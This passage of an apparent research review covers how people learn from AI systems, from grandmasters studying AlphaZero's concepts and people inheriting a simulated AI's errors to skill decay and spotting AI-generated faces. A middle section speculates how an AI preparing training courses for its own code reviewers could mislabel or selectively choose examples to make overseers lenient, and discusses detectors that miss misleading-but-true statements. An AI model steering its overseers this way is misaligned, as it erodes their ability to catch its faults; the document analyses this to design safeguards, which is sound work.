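Most directions found this way were useless for teaching, because they applied to a single position or repeated something the program had learned early. Schut and colleagues filtered them by trying to teach each one to another network. They collected positions in which the same weights separated good lines from bad, and set some aside for testing. The network they taught was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on the remaining positions to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the positions they had set aside.

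A second pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the final version's moves, to test whether any lesson from a stronger player would help as much. Pupils trained on a concept's own positions improved much faster on its test positions than those trained on random ones, so the examples taught something specific to that concept. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

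The novelty filter used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. For each set, Schut and colleagues calculated the main directions in which the network's representations varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept's weights from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

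Testing examples on a network first saves experts from studying hundreds of useless ones. But the student network had the same design as the teacher network, and an idea that is easy for such a network may be hard for a person. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also look new, because the novelty score reflects only what appears in their games.

### What four grandmasters learned

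Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied 13 of the concepts, three or four each. They first tried to find the best move in about four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts without help. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. The table gives the number of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

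| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one puzzle before the lesson, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to a different square first, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move helps because the advanced pawn exposes Black's king, and White can later give up the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying them and two of four new ones afterwards.

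After the lessons, scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The 2023 preprint of the study describes one concept that involves gaining space instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts should be at least about 0.32. Simply counting gains and losses gives even weaker evidence against chance. If the two were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

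The larger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the networks, had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they may have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, strange one, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that experienced players already search for unusual ideas. Practice with the puzzle format and differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the scores. A second group of strong players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then taken the same final test, as the second network pupil did. Without such a group, the results show that grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but not that they learned the 13 concepts.

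If the players did learn the patterns, their decades of chess experience helped. They could follow a line of AlphaZero's calculations and understand its purpose, so the study did not need verbal explanations. Schut and colleagues expect that other learners may need a different kind of teaching.

### Knowing who is right

Games are a good setting for learning from a machine because wins and losses show who plays better. A Go professional who doubts a program's strange move can play it out, and thousands of games have shown that the programs beat human players. The scores in these studies are meaningful for the same reason. In the grandmasters' test, answers were marked correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero plays better chess than the grandmasters do.

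Other fields offer weaker checks. For many skin lesions, a laboratory examination can settle the diagnosis, and the sun-damage clue also had a known cause. A code reviewer who learns an unfamiliar warning sign from a model can sometimes run the program and see whether it fails. But an overseer may also have to judge whether a long research summary is misleading, or whether an AI agent's plan carries a hidden risk that will take years to appear. If a model flags such a plan because of a pattern nobody recognises, she has no final score to help her check whether the pattern signals a real danger or is a quirk of the model's training.

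A teachability filter does not solve this, since one network can teach another a mistake as easily as a truth. A novelty filter does not solve it either, because errors that people don't make would also look new. Suppose a course raised overseers' agreement with a model from 25% to 47%, as the chess lessons did. The overseers might have learned to see faults that everyone had missed, or to make the model's mistakes. Only trustworthy verdicts from another source could show which had happened.

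## What learners pick up when the teacher is wrong or selective

Effective teaching passes on the teacher's errors as well as its knowledge. To tell the two apart, researchers need a task with known answers and an AI that gets some of them wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, built such a task and found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped getting its help.

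### People who kept an AI's mistakes

Participants looked at pictures of "tissue samples", each with 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. They knew the rule from the start. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells than dark did. After some practice, one group judged 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation above each. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

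In the second experiment, all 199 people then judged 25 more samples without the AI. People who had worked with the AI misjudged 18% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 5% for people who had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with the AI and alone, in one order or the other. Those who started with the AI later misjudged 33% of these samples on their own. Practising alone first did not protect the others, whose error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI.

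The people who had worked with the AI seem to have moved the line between the categories. Carelessness can't explain their mistakes, because they got 98–99% of the 60% dark samples right on their own, and those should be about as hard to judge. The AI's answers fitted a rule that put the line somewhere between 30% and 40% dark, not at 50%. Anyone who adopted that rule would also put evenly mixed samples on the dark side. Vicente and Matute included five such samples in the unaided test, although the AI had never given advice on any. People who had worked with the AI put 58% of them on the dark side in the second experiment and 74% in the third, compared with 43% and 53% for people who hadn't.

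In the third experiment, some of the people who had the AI first must have repeated its mistake often and others hardly ever. Their error rates on the ten relevant samples had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, compared with about 15 if everyone had been equally likely to make the mistake.

### Replications, warnings and a field study

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 86 medical students, who might have taken a diagnosis more seriously. In two of three new experiments, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) moved the AI's mistake to samples that were 60% dark. The table gives people's unaided error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. In the last row, the people who worked alone had read a warning about AI errors, but those who had worked with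 the AI had not.

| Experiment | After working with the AI | Without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | 24% | 6% |

The medical students may also have retained some of what the AI got right. On the other samples with a clear answer, students who had worked with the AI made almost no errors once they worked without it, while the control group made errors on 2%. That 2% is only about a dozen mistakes among 43 people, so one or two careless students could account for the difference.

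Warning people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes helps somewhat, but how much is unclear. In the second of the 2026 experiments, people who read such a warning made fewer errors over the whole task. In the third, the unaided error rate was 15% for people who had the AI with a warning, 24% for those who had it without one, and 6% for those who never had it. The 15% was not significantly different from either of the other rates, so the warning might have removed most of the inherited error or hardly any. Over 80% of the people who had the AI said they had noticed it making errors, with or without a warning. The warnings did not measurably change how people judged the evenly mixed samples.

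These tests all took place in the same session as the training, and the medical students never found out whether their answers were right. An overseer who sometimes learns how a case turned out might correct a bad habit sooner. But overseers often have no simple rule to judge by, and these participants kept making the AI's mistakes even though they had one.

A separate research group found a similar drift in a different task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. People saw an AI's estimate only after answering, so they could not copy it. One AI overstated the percentage by about 25 points. People's own estimates averaged 2.7 points too high while they worked with it, compared with 0.6 beforehand. An accurate AI reduced people's average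 error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to people's earlier performance, the biased AI worsened their bias about as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore be unable to report a bias they have picked up from an AI.

Biases can also grow as they pass between people and AI. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. New participants who worked with this network went from answering "sad" 50% of the time to 56%. If overseers' verdicts train the next AI system, and that system trains the next overseers, a small error could grow in the same way.

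In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI models' biases in predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the forecasts moved towards the answers AI models give, but no more than one would expect from forecasters learning what was happening. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it did not measure how many forecasters consulted a model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether people who rely on AI pick up its errors.

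### Lessons that mislead without a wrong label

The simulated AI taught people a mistake by giving wrong labels, but correctly labeled examples can also mislead if they are unrepresentative. Glickman and Sharot showed people AI-generated portraits of financial managers. About 85% were of white men, far above their real share of the profession. Participants then became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was a financial manager. Enhanced images of moles can mislead in the same way if they all look alike, as can edited photographs of grasses if the landscape changes along with the plant.

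A teacher may also choose true examples because they suggest something false. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, studied this with a game in which a "pirate" had to hide which of four treasure maps was real. The pirate had to give an explorer a hint made up of a few true treasure locations. Some hints were uninformative, while others used locations that together resembled one of the false maps. People playing the pirate chose misleading hints more often when the explorer believed the hint came from a teammate. Preschoolers can also choose evidence this way. In *Controlling the message*, 18 of the 32 children asked to deceive someone picked the set of blocks that best suggested the false rule.

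Trust matters because people consider why they are being shown an example. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes experiments in which learners drew different conclusions from the same examples depending on whether a knowledgeable person had chosen them. Considering how examples were chosen is sensible with an honest teacher, who has no reason to leave out informative cases, but it makes a dishonest teacher's omissions more misleading.

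### A learner with a single boundary

A very simple learner shows how much damage selection alone can do. Suppose cases lie evenly between 0 and 1, and every case from 0.5 upward is bad. The learner doesn't know this. It sets its boundary midway between the nearest good and bad examples it has seen:

boundary = (highest good example + lowest bad example) / 2.

If the learner is shown a good case at 0.1 and a bad one at 0.6, it puts the boundary at 0.35. It then wrongly flags every case from 0.35 to 0.5, which is 15% of all cases, even though both labels were correct. The table shows the results for other correctly labelled pairs.

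| Good example | Bad example | Boundary | Share of all cases misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 15%, all good cases flagged as bad |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 15%, all bad cases passed as good |
| Just below 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25%, all bad cases passed as good |

The last pair makes the learner miss half of all the bad cases, and no correctly labelled pair can make it miss more. Even a thousand correctly labelled examples would leave the learner's boundary at 0.35 if the nearest ones were at 0.1 and 0.6. By contrast, 20 examples drawn at random would leave the learner misjudging only about 2.4% of cases on average. The harm comes from the teacher choosing which cases to leave out.

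The calculation that finds the best pair for teaching can also find the worst. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) treats both as the problem of finding a small set of examples that will bring a learner to a chosen target. When the target is false, this is an attack known as training-set poisoning. People learn less neatly than this, but the participants who adopted the AI's mistake with the tissue samples behaved much like a learner whose boundary had moved to 0.35.

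### When an AI prepares lessons for its own overseers

A company whose AI writes most of its code might ask the same model to train its code reviewers with hundreds of labelled code changes. But the model would probably mislabel or leave out the faults it can't recognise, and it is likely to leave those same faults in its own code. The reviewers would get better at finding faults the model already catches, but they might get worse at finding the ones it misses, which are the ones the company needs them to find, because the course would have taught them that such code is fine. A different model could prepare the course, but models from different companies share many of their errors.

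This could happen without any intention to mislead. The tissue experiments show that people can adopt an AI's systematic errors and extend them to new cases. The participants weren't judging an AI system's work, so applying the result to overseers is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

Deliberate steering by a model is more speculative. To make reviewers more lenient, a model could pair acceptable changes that are close to the line with blatant failures, as the 0.4 and 0.9 examples do. Reviewers would then pass moderately bad code, even though every label in the course was correct. None of the experiments described so far shows a model doing this to its overseers. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that two of three small models could, when told to, mislead without stating falsehoods, and that detectors trained to spot false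 statements generally caught this less often than lies. But those models only chose among three prepared answers. Planning a misleading course would also require predicting how reviewers learn, which teaching algorithms such as STRICT already try to do.

A company could even make a course misleading by accident while trying to improve it. Suppose it tries several versions and keeps the one after which reviewers work fastest and reject the fewest changes. That rule favours the version that makes reviewers most lenient, even if neither the company nor the model was aiming for that.

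### What each safeguard misses

Someone other than the AI can check the labels. In the tissue task, one recommendation in six was wrong, so checking 17 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding the pattern behind the errors would take more work. Checking labels doesn't reveal whether the examples were chosen selectively, since the examples at 0.1 and 0.6 would both pass. It also fails if the checkers learned from the same AI and share its mistakes, or if nobody can establish the right answer.

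Testing learners on held-out cases from a source other than the AI can catch harm from any of these faults. A learner who puts the boundary at 0.35 instead of 0.5 would get about 15 of 100 randomly drawn cases wrong. If the AI also wrote the test, it could leave out every case between 0.35 and 0.5, and the learner would get a perfect score. Even an independent test can miss a rare blind spot. If the training had taught reviewers to accept a fault that occurs in 1% of changes, there is a 37% chance that a test of 100 random changes would contain no example of it.

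An overall score can also hide an inherited error. In the second tissue experiment, people who had worked with the AI judged about 94% of the clear-cut samples correctly on their own, compared with 98% for those who had not. A manager might be satisfied with 94% and never notice that most of the errors involved one kind of sample. To find that out, she would have to score each kind separately, which she could do only if she had thought to group the samples that way.

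Using several teachers can fill the gaps that one leaves. If a second teacher showed the simple learner a good case at 0.45, its boundary would move from 0.35 to 0.525, and it would misjudge only 2.5% of cases. But this works only if the second teacher differs from the first. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, all of them now old. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated judges. The correlation probably overstates how much the models' flaws overlap, because a surprising event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, AI teachers from three companies may offer much less variety than three independent teachers would. Human teachers may differ more, but if they all draw on the same collection of cases, they will all miss the cases it leaves out.

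An audit of omissions compares the course with all the cases it could have included. In the boundary example, half of all cases lie between 0.1 and 0.6, and an auditor would easily see that the lesson contained none of them. Code changes vary in many more ways, so an auditor might compare their length, programming language and type of fault but miss a gap in something she hadn't thought to measure. If the AI generated the examples, there may be no list of rejected cases, and she would then have to compare the course with real code changes from elsewhere.

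A gap in the examples doesn't prove that a lesson is bad, either. The examples at 0.48 and 0.52 leave out nearly everything but still teach the boundary accurately, and novices in L-WISE learned more from selected easy pictures than from random ones. An auditor who insisted on a representative sample would reject both lessons. Before any reviewer takes a course, she could instead train a simple program on it and test the program on independently checked cases. This would expose a course that put the boundary at 0.35, but only if the program learns from the examples roughly as people do.

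## How long a trained skill lasts and when it goes out of date

A code reviewer can pass a fair test in January and do badly in July. She may have forgotten some of what she learned, or she may remember it all but now be reviewing code from a newer model that makes different mistakes. Repeating her training would help if she has forgotten, but if the mistakes have changed, it would only review ones that no longer occur. The company could find out which has happened by testing her on cases from both January and July. If she has forgotten, she will probably do badly on both sets, but if her knowledge is out of date, she will do badly only on the July cases.

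### How much people forget

Medical students who take a short course in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) seem to lose about half of their improvement within a month. In *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills* (Bojsen, Räder and colleagues, 2015), 203 students in Copenhagen received about three hours of online teaching, including 15 practice tracings with feedback. They took one test before the course, another straight after it, and a third after a short, medium or long delay, chosen at random. Each student took only one delayed test because taking a test is itself practice.

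Three other studies retested learners between four months and a year after training. *Effectiveness of blended learning versus lectures alone on ECG analysis and interpretation* compared lectures with a course that combined lectures and online study. *Dermatology undergraduate skin cancer training* retested 30 students a year after they learned to diagnose skin tumours from pictures. *Effectiveness of point of care ultrasound (POCUS) simulation course and skills retention* followed Japanese nurse practitioners who had learned to read ultrasound images. The table gives average scores out of 100, except for the skin tumours, where it gives the median number of correct answers out of 25.

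| Course | Delay | Before | Straight after | After the delay | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, online | 2–4 weeks | 53.9 | 67.4 | 60.2 | 53% |
| ECG, online | 10–12 weeks | 53.6 | 71.4 | 60.8 | 60% |
| ECG, online | 18–20 weeks | 50.6 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 48% |
| ECG, lectures | 6 months | 31.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 | 66% |
| ECG, lectures and online | 6 months | 31.0 | 75.3 | 57.7 | 40% |
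| Skin tumours | 12 months | 2.5 | 9 | 6 | 46% |
| Ultrasound | 4 months | 37.1 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 2% |

In the Copenhagen study, the loss was about as large after one month as after four or five. This suggests that people forget quickly at first and then hold steady. The drop could also have come from the delayed test, which used new tracings. If these were harder than the ones in the test before it, scores would have dropped by a similar amount at every delay even if nobody had forgotten anything. Rapid early forgetting is still plausible, since Bojsen and colleagues cite a study of an online diabetes course in which doctors lost half of their gains within three to eight days.

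How much people learn can matter more than how fast they forget. The students who had lectures and online study lost more points than those who had only lectures, but after six months they still scored higher than the lecture-only group had on the day its course ended. In Copenhagen, the more experienced students forgot more. Juniors and seniors improved by about the same amount, but the juniors kept 10.7 points of their gain and the seniors only 4.7.

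The nurse practitioners forgot almost nothing in four months. They may have kept reading ultrasound images at work, which would have maintained the skill, but the scores alone don't show whether they did.

All of these courses taught some theory along with the pictures. There is less evidence on how long people retain what they learn from labelled examples alone. Students who studied synthetic retinal scans did at least as well a week later. In Talbot's trial, the pathology residents' scores on prostate tissue fell by several points over two months.

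*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined many studies of skills that people had stopped using. Within a day of training, performance had fallen by about 0.1 standard deviations. After more than a year it had fallen by 1.4, which would put the average person below roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed. Reviewing code is a mental task that demands accuracy, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster, at least for someone who stops doing it.

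### Refreshing a skill

Most overseers keep practicing after their training ends. A code reviewer, for example, reads code every day, but she seldom finds out whether her verdicts were right, and practice without that information may do little to maintain her skill. Bojsen and colleagues asked their students how many ECGs they had read since the course and found no relation between that number and how much skill the students had lost.

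Refresher practice with known answers looks more promising. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on testing, concludes that people remember material better after recalling it from memory than after studying it again. The benefit can extend to related, untested material. A short quiz every few weeks may be a better refresher than rereading the course notes. Medical students who answered occasional ECG quizzes during their clinical year did better on a final test than students who had no quizzes, although the quizzes also gave them more practice.

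Spreading lessons out in this way does not guarantee that people retain them. *SpacED POCUS* reports a randomised trial of an ultrasound course that used spaced questions. After six months, scores on blood vessels had fallen by 16.7 percentage points. The falls in the other topics were not statistically significant, but the lung score was down by ten points, and students had not clearly improved on the heart to begin with. Only the scans for injured patients showed both a clear gain and no sign of a loss.

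### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports have built refresher practice into the job. For more than two decades, screeners have worked with a system called threat image projection, which keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. Every so often, the software merges one into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, she sees a message that the threat was fictional and checks the bag again without the added image. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message showing what she missed.

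Ordinary screening can't provide this feedback, because a screener who misses a real knife will probably never hear about it. The insertions also let her employer measure her detection rate under working conditions, when she is tired and doesn't know a test is coming.

In *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) used the insertions to evaluate a separate computer course that showed screeners X-rays of bags and adapted to their performance. Screeners who took the course later detected more of the fictional threats at work, including items that had not appeared in the course. This is good evidence that recurrent training improves detection on the job. It does not show what effect the insertions have by themselves, because the study used them to measure performance, not to train screeners.

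People can lose some of the benefit of training when the targets change even slightly. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) had people search for knives in X-rays of cluttered bags over five sessions. Participants got better and faster, but did worse again when shown knives they had not seen before. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at searching the bag. That learning would be unlikely to help with threats that look nothing like knives.

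The library therefore limits what screeners learn from it. If it is small, they learn to recognize its particular guns. If the merging leaves faint traces, they may learn to spot those traces instead of the threats, as students trained on generated X-rays might. The library also won't include a new type of bomb until somebody has found one or thought of it.

### Why people miss rare faults

Inserted threats also counteract people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

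Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that when bad cases are rare, people mainly need more evidence before calling a case bad, while their ability to tell bad cases from good ones (d′) stays about the same.

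A sensible person would drift this way, as an example shows. Suppose 1% of code changes are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 changes.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty changes | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 good changes | 990 | 8,910 |

She raises 1,070 flags, and only 80 of them, about 7%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

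*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of cases that are faulty, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If half of the changes were faulty, 89% of the same reviewer's flags would be right. At 1%, she would have to bring her false-alarm rate down from 10% to about 0.8% before even half of her flags were right.

At work, then, she raises 13 or 14 flags for every real fault she finds, and programmers complain about the false alarms, so she will become more reluctant to flag anything. If she wanted only to give the most correct verdicts, the best threshold for her d′ of 2.12 would catch about 14% of the faults and flag almost no good changes. She would then give 9,907 correct verdicts in 10,000 instead of 8,990, but she would miss 86 of the 100 faults.

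Most of the training described so far, including the hip X-ray course, used far more bad cases than people meet at work. This is efficient, because a course with one fault in a hundred cases would need thousands of cases to show a few dozen faults. But people also learn from the course how often to expect a fault. A reviewer who has just finished one will flag too much at first, and then her threshold for flagging will rise as she discovers how rare faults are. Her score on a test where half the cases are faulty will not predict how many faults she misses a year later.

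A company could keep using the balanced set to teach people to tell the two kinds apart and use a realistic mixture for the final test. The test would measure the threshold people actually use but would not keep it from shifting. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to prevent such a shift, and most failed. But short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept a good threshold when they returned to pictures in which targets were rare.

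A company could also insert artificial faults into everyday work, but it would take many of them to change how common faults seem. Raising the fault rate from 1% to 10% would require adding ten faulty changes to every hundred real ones. Reviewers would have a tenth more work, and someone would have to make sure no planted faults reached customers.

### Learning to spot AI-generated faces

Even a skill kept fresh by practice can go out of date if the thing people are judging changes. AI-generated faces, for example, have changed quickly. Untrained people now do worse than guessing on faces from the better generators, because they call these faces real more often than they do photographs of real people.

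Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson. People were shown flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on ten faces with feedback. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network. The two experiments included 664 people, 283 of whom had an exceptional ability to recognise faces. In the first experiment, people judged one face at a time. The trained and untrained groups were different people.

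| Viewers | AI faces caught, untrained | AI faces caught, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Exceptional face recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

After training, typical viewers identified 51% of AI faces, up from 31%, but their d′ was close to zero, which means they also called about half of the real faces fake. Training removed their bias towards AI faces but left them performing at chance. The exceptional recognisers did learn to tell the faces apart. Their averages imply that they still called about 37% of real faces fake but caught many more of the generated ones. In the second experiment, where people had to pick the AI face out of a pair, training made a smaller difference. Accuracy rose from 42% to 48% for typical viewers and from 54% to 64% for exceptional ones. Gray and colleagues did not test anyone again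 later.

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Australian National University, had better results with ordinary people by directing their attention to the overall impression a face makes instead of its flaws. The 45 participants considered each face's distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness (Australian National University, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, 2026). Nobody told them how to use these qualities. Everyone improved on new faces, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants came close to a perfect score.

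Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so part of this gain again came from people no longer being fooled. But near-perfect scores require the ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, and results from a separate group that took the test twice showed that practice did not explain the gains. A Canadian team repeated the training online with similar success. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that the training took less than an hour.

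### What remains after two or three weeks

A similar course from the University of Southampton, DISCERN-AI, has the best evidence that its effects last. It teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces and highly polished pictures are more likely to be generated, and memorable or quirky faces are more likely to be real. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people. In two of them, people took a shortened version of the course and were still better than chance 20 days later. Without training, people did worse than chance. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that the follow-up test was a surprise, so people had no reason to study for it.

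The benefit of lessons about flaws seems to fade faster. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images of all kinds, using data from 1,112 people. The best lesson described five common types of error and illustrated each with a picture, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. People who took it recognised 74.3% of AI images, compared with 61.3% for a control group that had no lesson. Two weeks later, the figures were 68.4% and 63.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only about 130 people remained in each group by then, so the true difference could have been anything from roughly zero to ten percentage points.

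Geissler and colleagues' lessons may have made people more suspicious of real pictures, although the team concludes that they did not. People who took the best lesson recognised 80% of real images, compared with 84% in the control group, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. Based on the average hit and false-alarm rates, d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, rose only from about 1.28 to 1.49. Much of the 13-point improvement in spotting fakes therefore came from a greater readiness to call images fake.

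In another of the five lessons, people judged ten images and learned the right answer after each. This had no measurable effect. But novices needed hundreds of examples to learn to read hip X-rays, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer practice would work.

### A talk for intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government analysts who judge images for a living. The analysts judged whether about 40 images were real or AI-generated, attended a half-hour talk, and then judged about 40 more. The talk included 50 AI-generated images and seven real photographs, and covered the errors that AI-generated images tend to contain. One group saw image set A before the talk and set B afterwards, while the other saw the sets in the opposite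 order. The table gives the accuracy implied by the paper's statistical model.

| Images | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

On the same images, analysts who had heard the talk scored five or six points higher than those who had not. Kamali and colleagues report a gain of nine points because they misread their model. One group scored 72% on set A before the talk and 73% on set B after it, a gain of one point. The other scored 68% on set B before the talk and 78% on set A after it, a gain of ten. The reported nine points are the difference between these two gains. Since both groups attended the talk, that difference shows that set A was easier than set B and doesn't measure the talk's effect.

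The same mistake affects the paper's most striking conclusion, that analysts improved mainly at recognising real photographs. In a proper comparison, accuracy rose by about three points on real photographs and eight on AI-generated images. These smaller figures fit a separate analysis in the paper that averages over both groups. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 (*p* = 0.003), with a slight shift towards calling images AI-generated.

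The analysts learned to discriminate better, but all of them heard the talk, and some of the gain may have come from practice. They took no later test. The images came from generators that were current in 2024, so by the time the paper appeared in June 2026, the analysts' new skill applied to models about two years old.

### Lasting signs and passing flaws

People who learn to spot generated faces by looking for a middle tooth have learned a flaw of one generator, and the skill will stop helping when its successor draws teeth correctly. Gray and colleagues describe this happening with morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. Training helped when the pictures still had blurred hair and jawlines. In a later study, researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin, and the training had no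 effect.

Courses can give opposite advice. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin because it does not separate real faces from generated ones, while Geissler and colleagues' lessons listed glossy, shiny skin as a warning sign. Both may be right for the pictures they used, since the first course used portraits from StyleGAN2 and the second used images from programs such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. If so, someone trained on one kind of picture would apply the wrong advice to the other.

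Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will outlast individual flaws as cues, because the impressions come from the way generators work. Scientific American explains that a generator learns patterns shared by millions of pictures and composes a typical face from them, so its faces tend to look average and a little too balanced. A more powerful generator trained in the same way might still do this. The Southampton researchers found that computer models using their course's cues reached 94% accuracy, so the cues contain plenty of information, at least for those faces.

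The Australian National University's account notes that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. But they could just as easily avoid pictures that look too symmetrical, which weakens the argument. They could generate a hundred faces and choose a lopsided one, or a company could train a generator to produce more unusual faces. Dawel says her team has yet to find out whether the training works for other generators and whether it lasts.

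Newer images are hard for people without training. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, collected 233 rounds of an online game in which people judged 20 pictures each. For the fakes, he picked the most realistic images from Midjourney version 7. Players averaged 54%, and those who played again hardly improved. The analysts had scored about 70% on 2024 images before their talk, but the figures are not directly comparable because Pavão chose difficult pictures.

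None of these experiments trained people on one generator's output and tested them on a later generator's, which would show which signs of a fake last and which disappear in newer generators. This test would be easy to run with faces, since anyone can generate a thousand new ones in an afternoon and know that they are all fake.

The same test would be much harder with code, because faults are rare and somebody has to find them first. Suppose a company wanted to know whether its reviewers, who caught 80% of the old model's faults, now catch only 60% of the new model's. To have a good chance of detecting a drop that large, it would need about 80 faulty changes from each model. If 1% of changes are faulty, the company would have to determine correctly whether each of about 8,000 changes from the new model is faulty. It might well have switched to a newer model before it finished.

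## Training people to check the answers of AI systems

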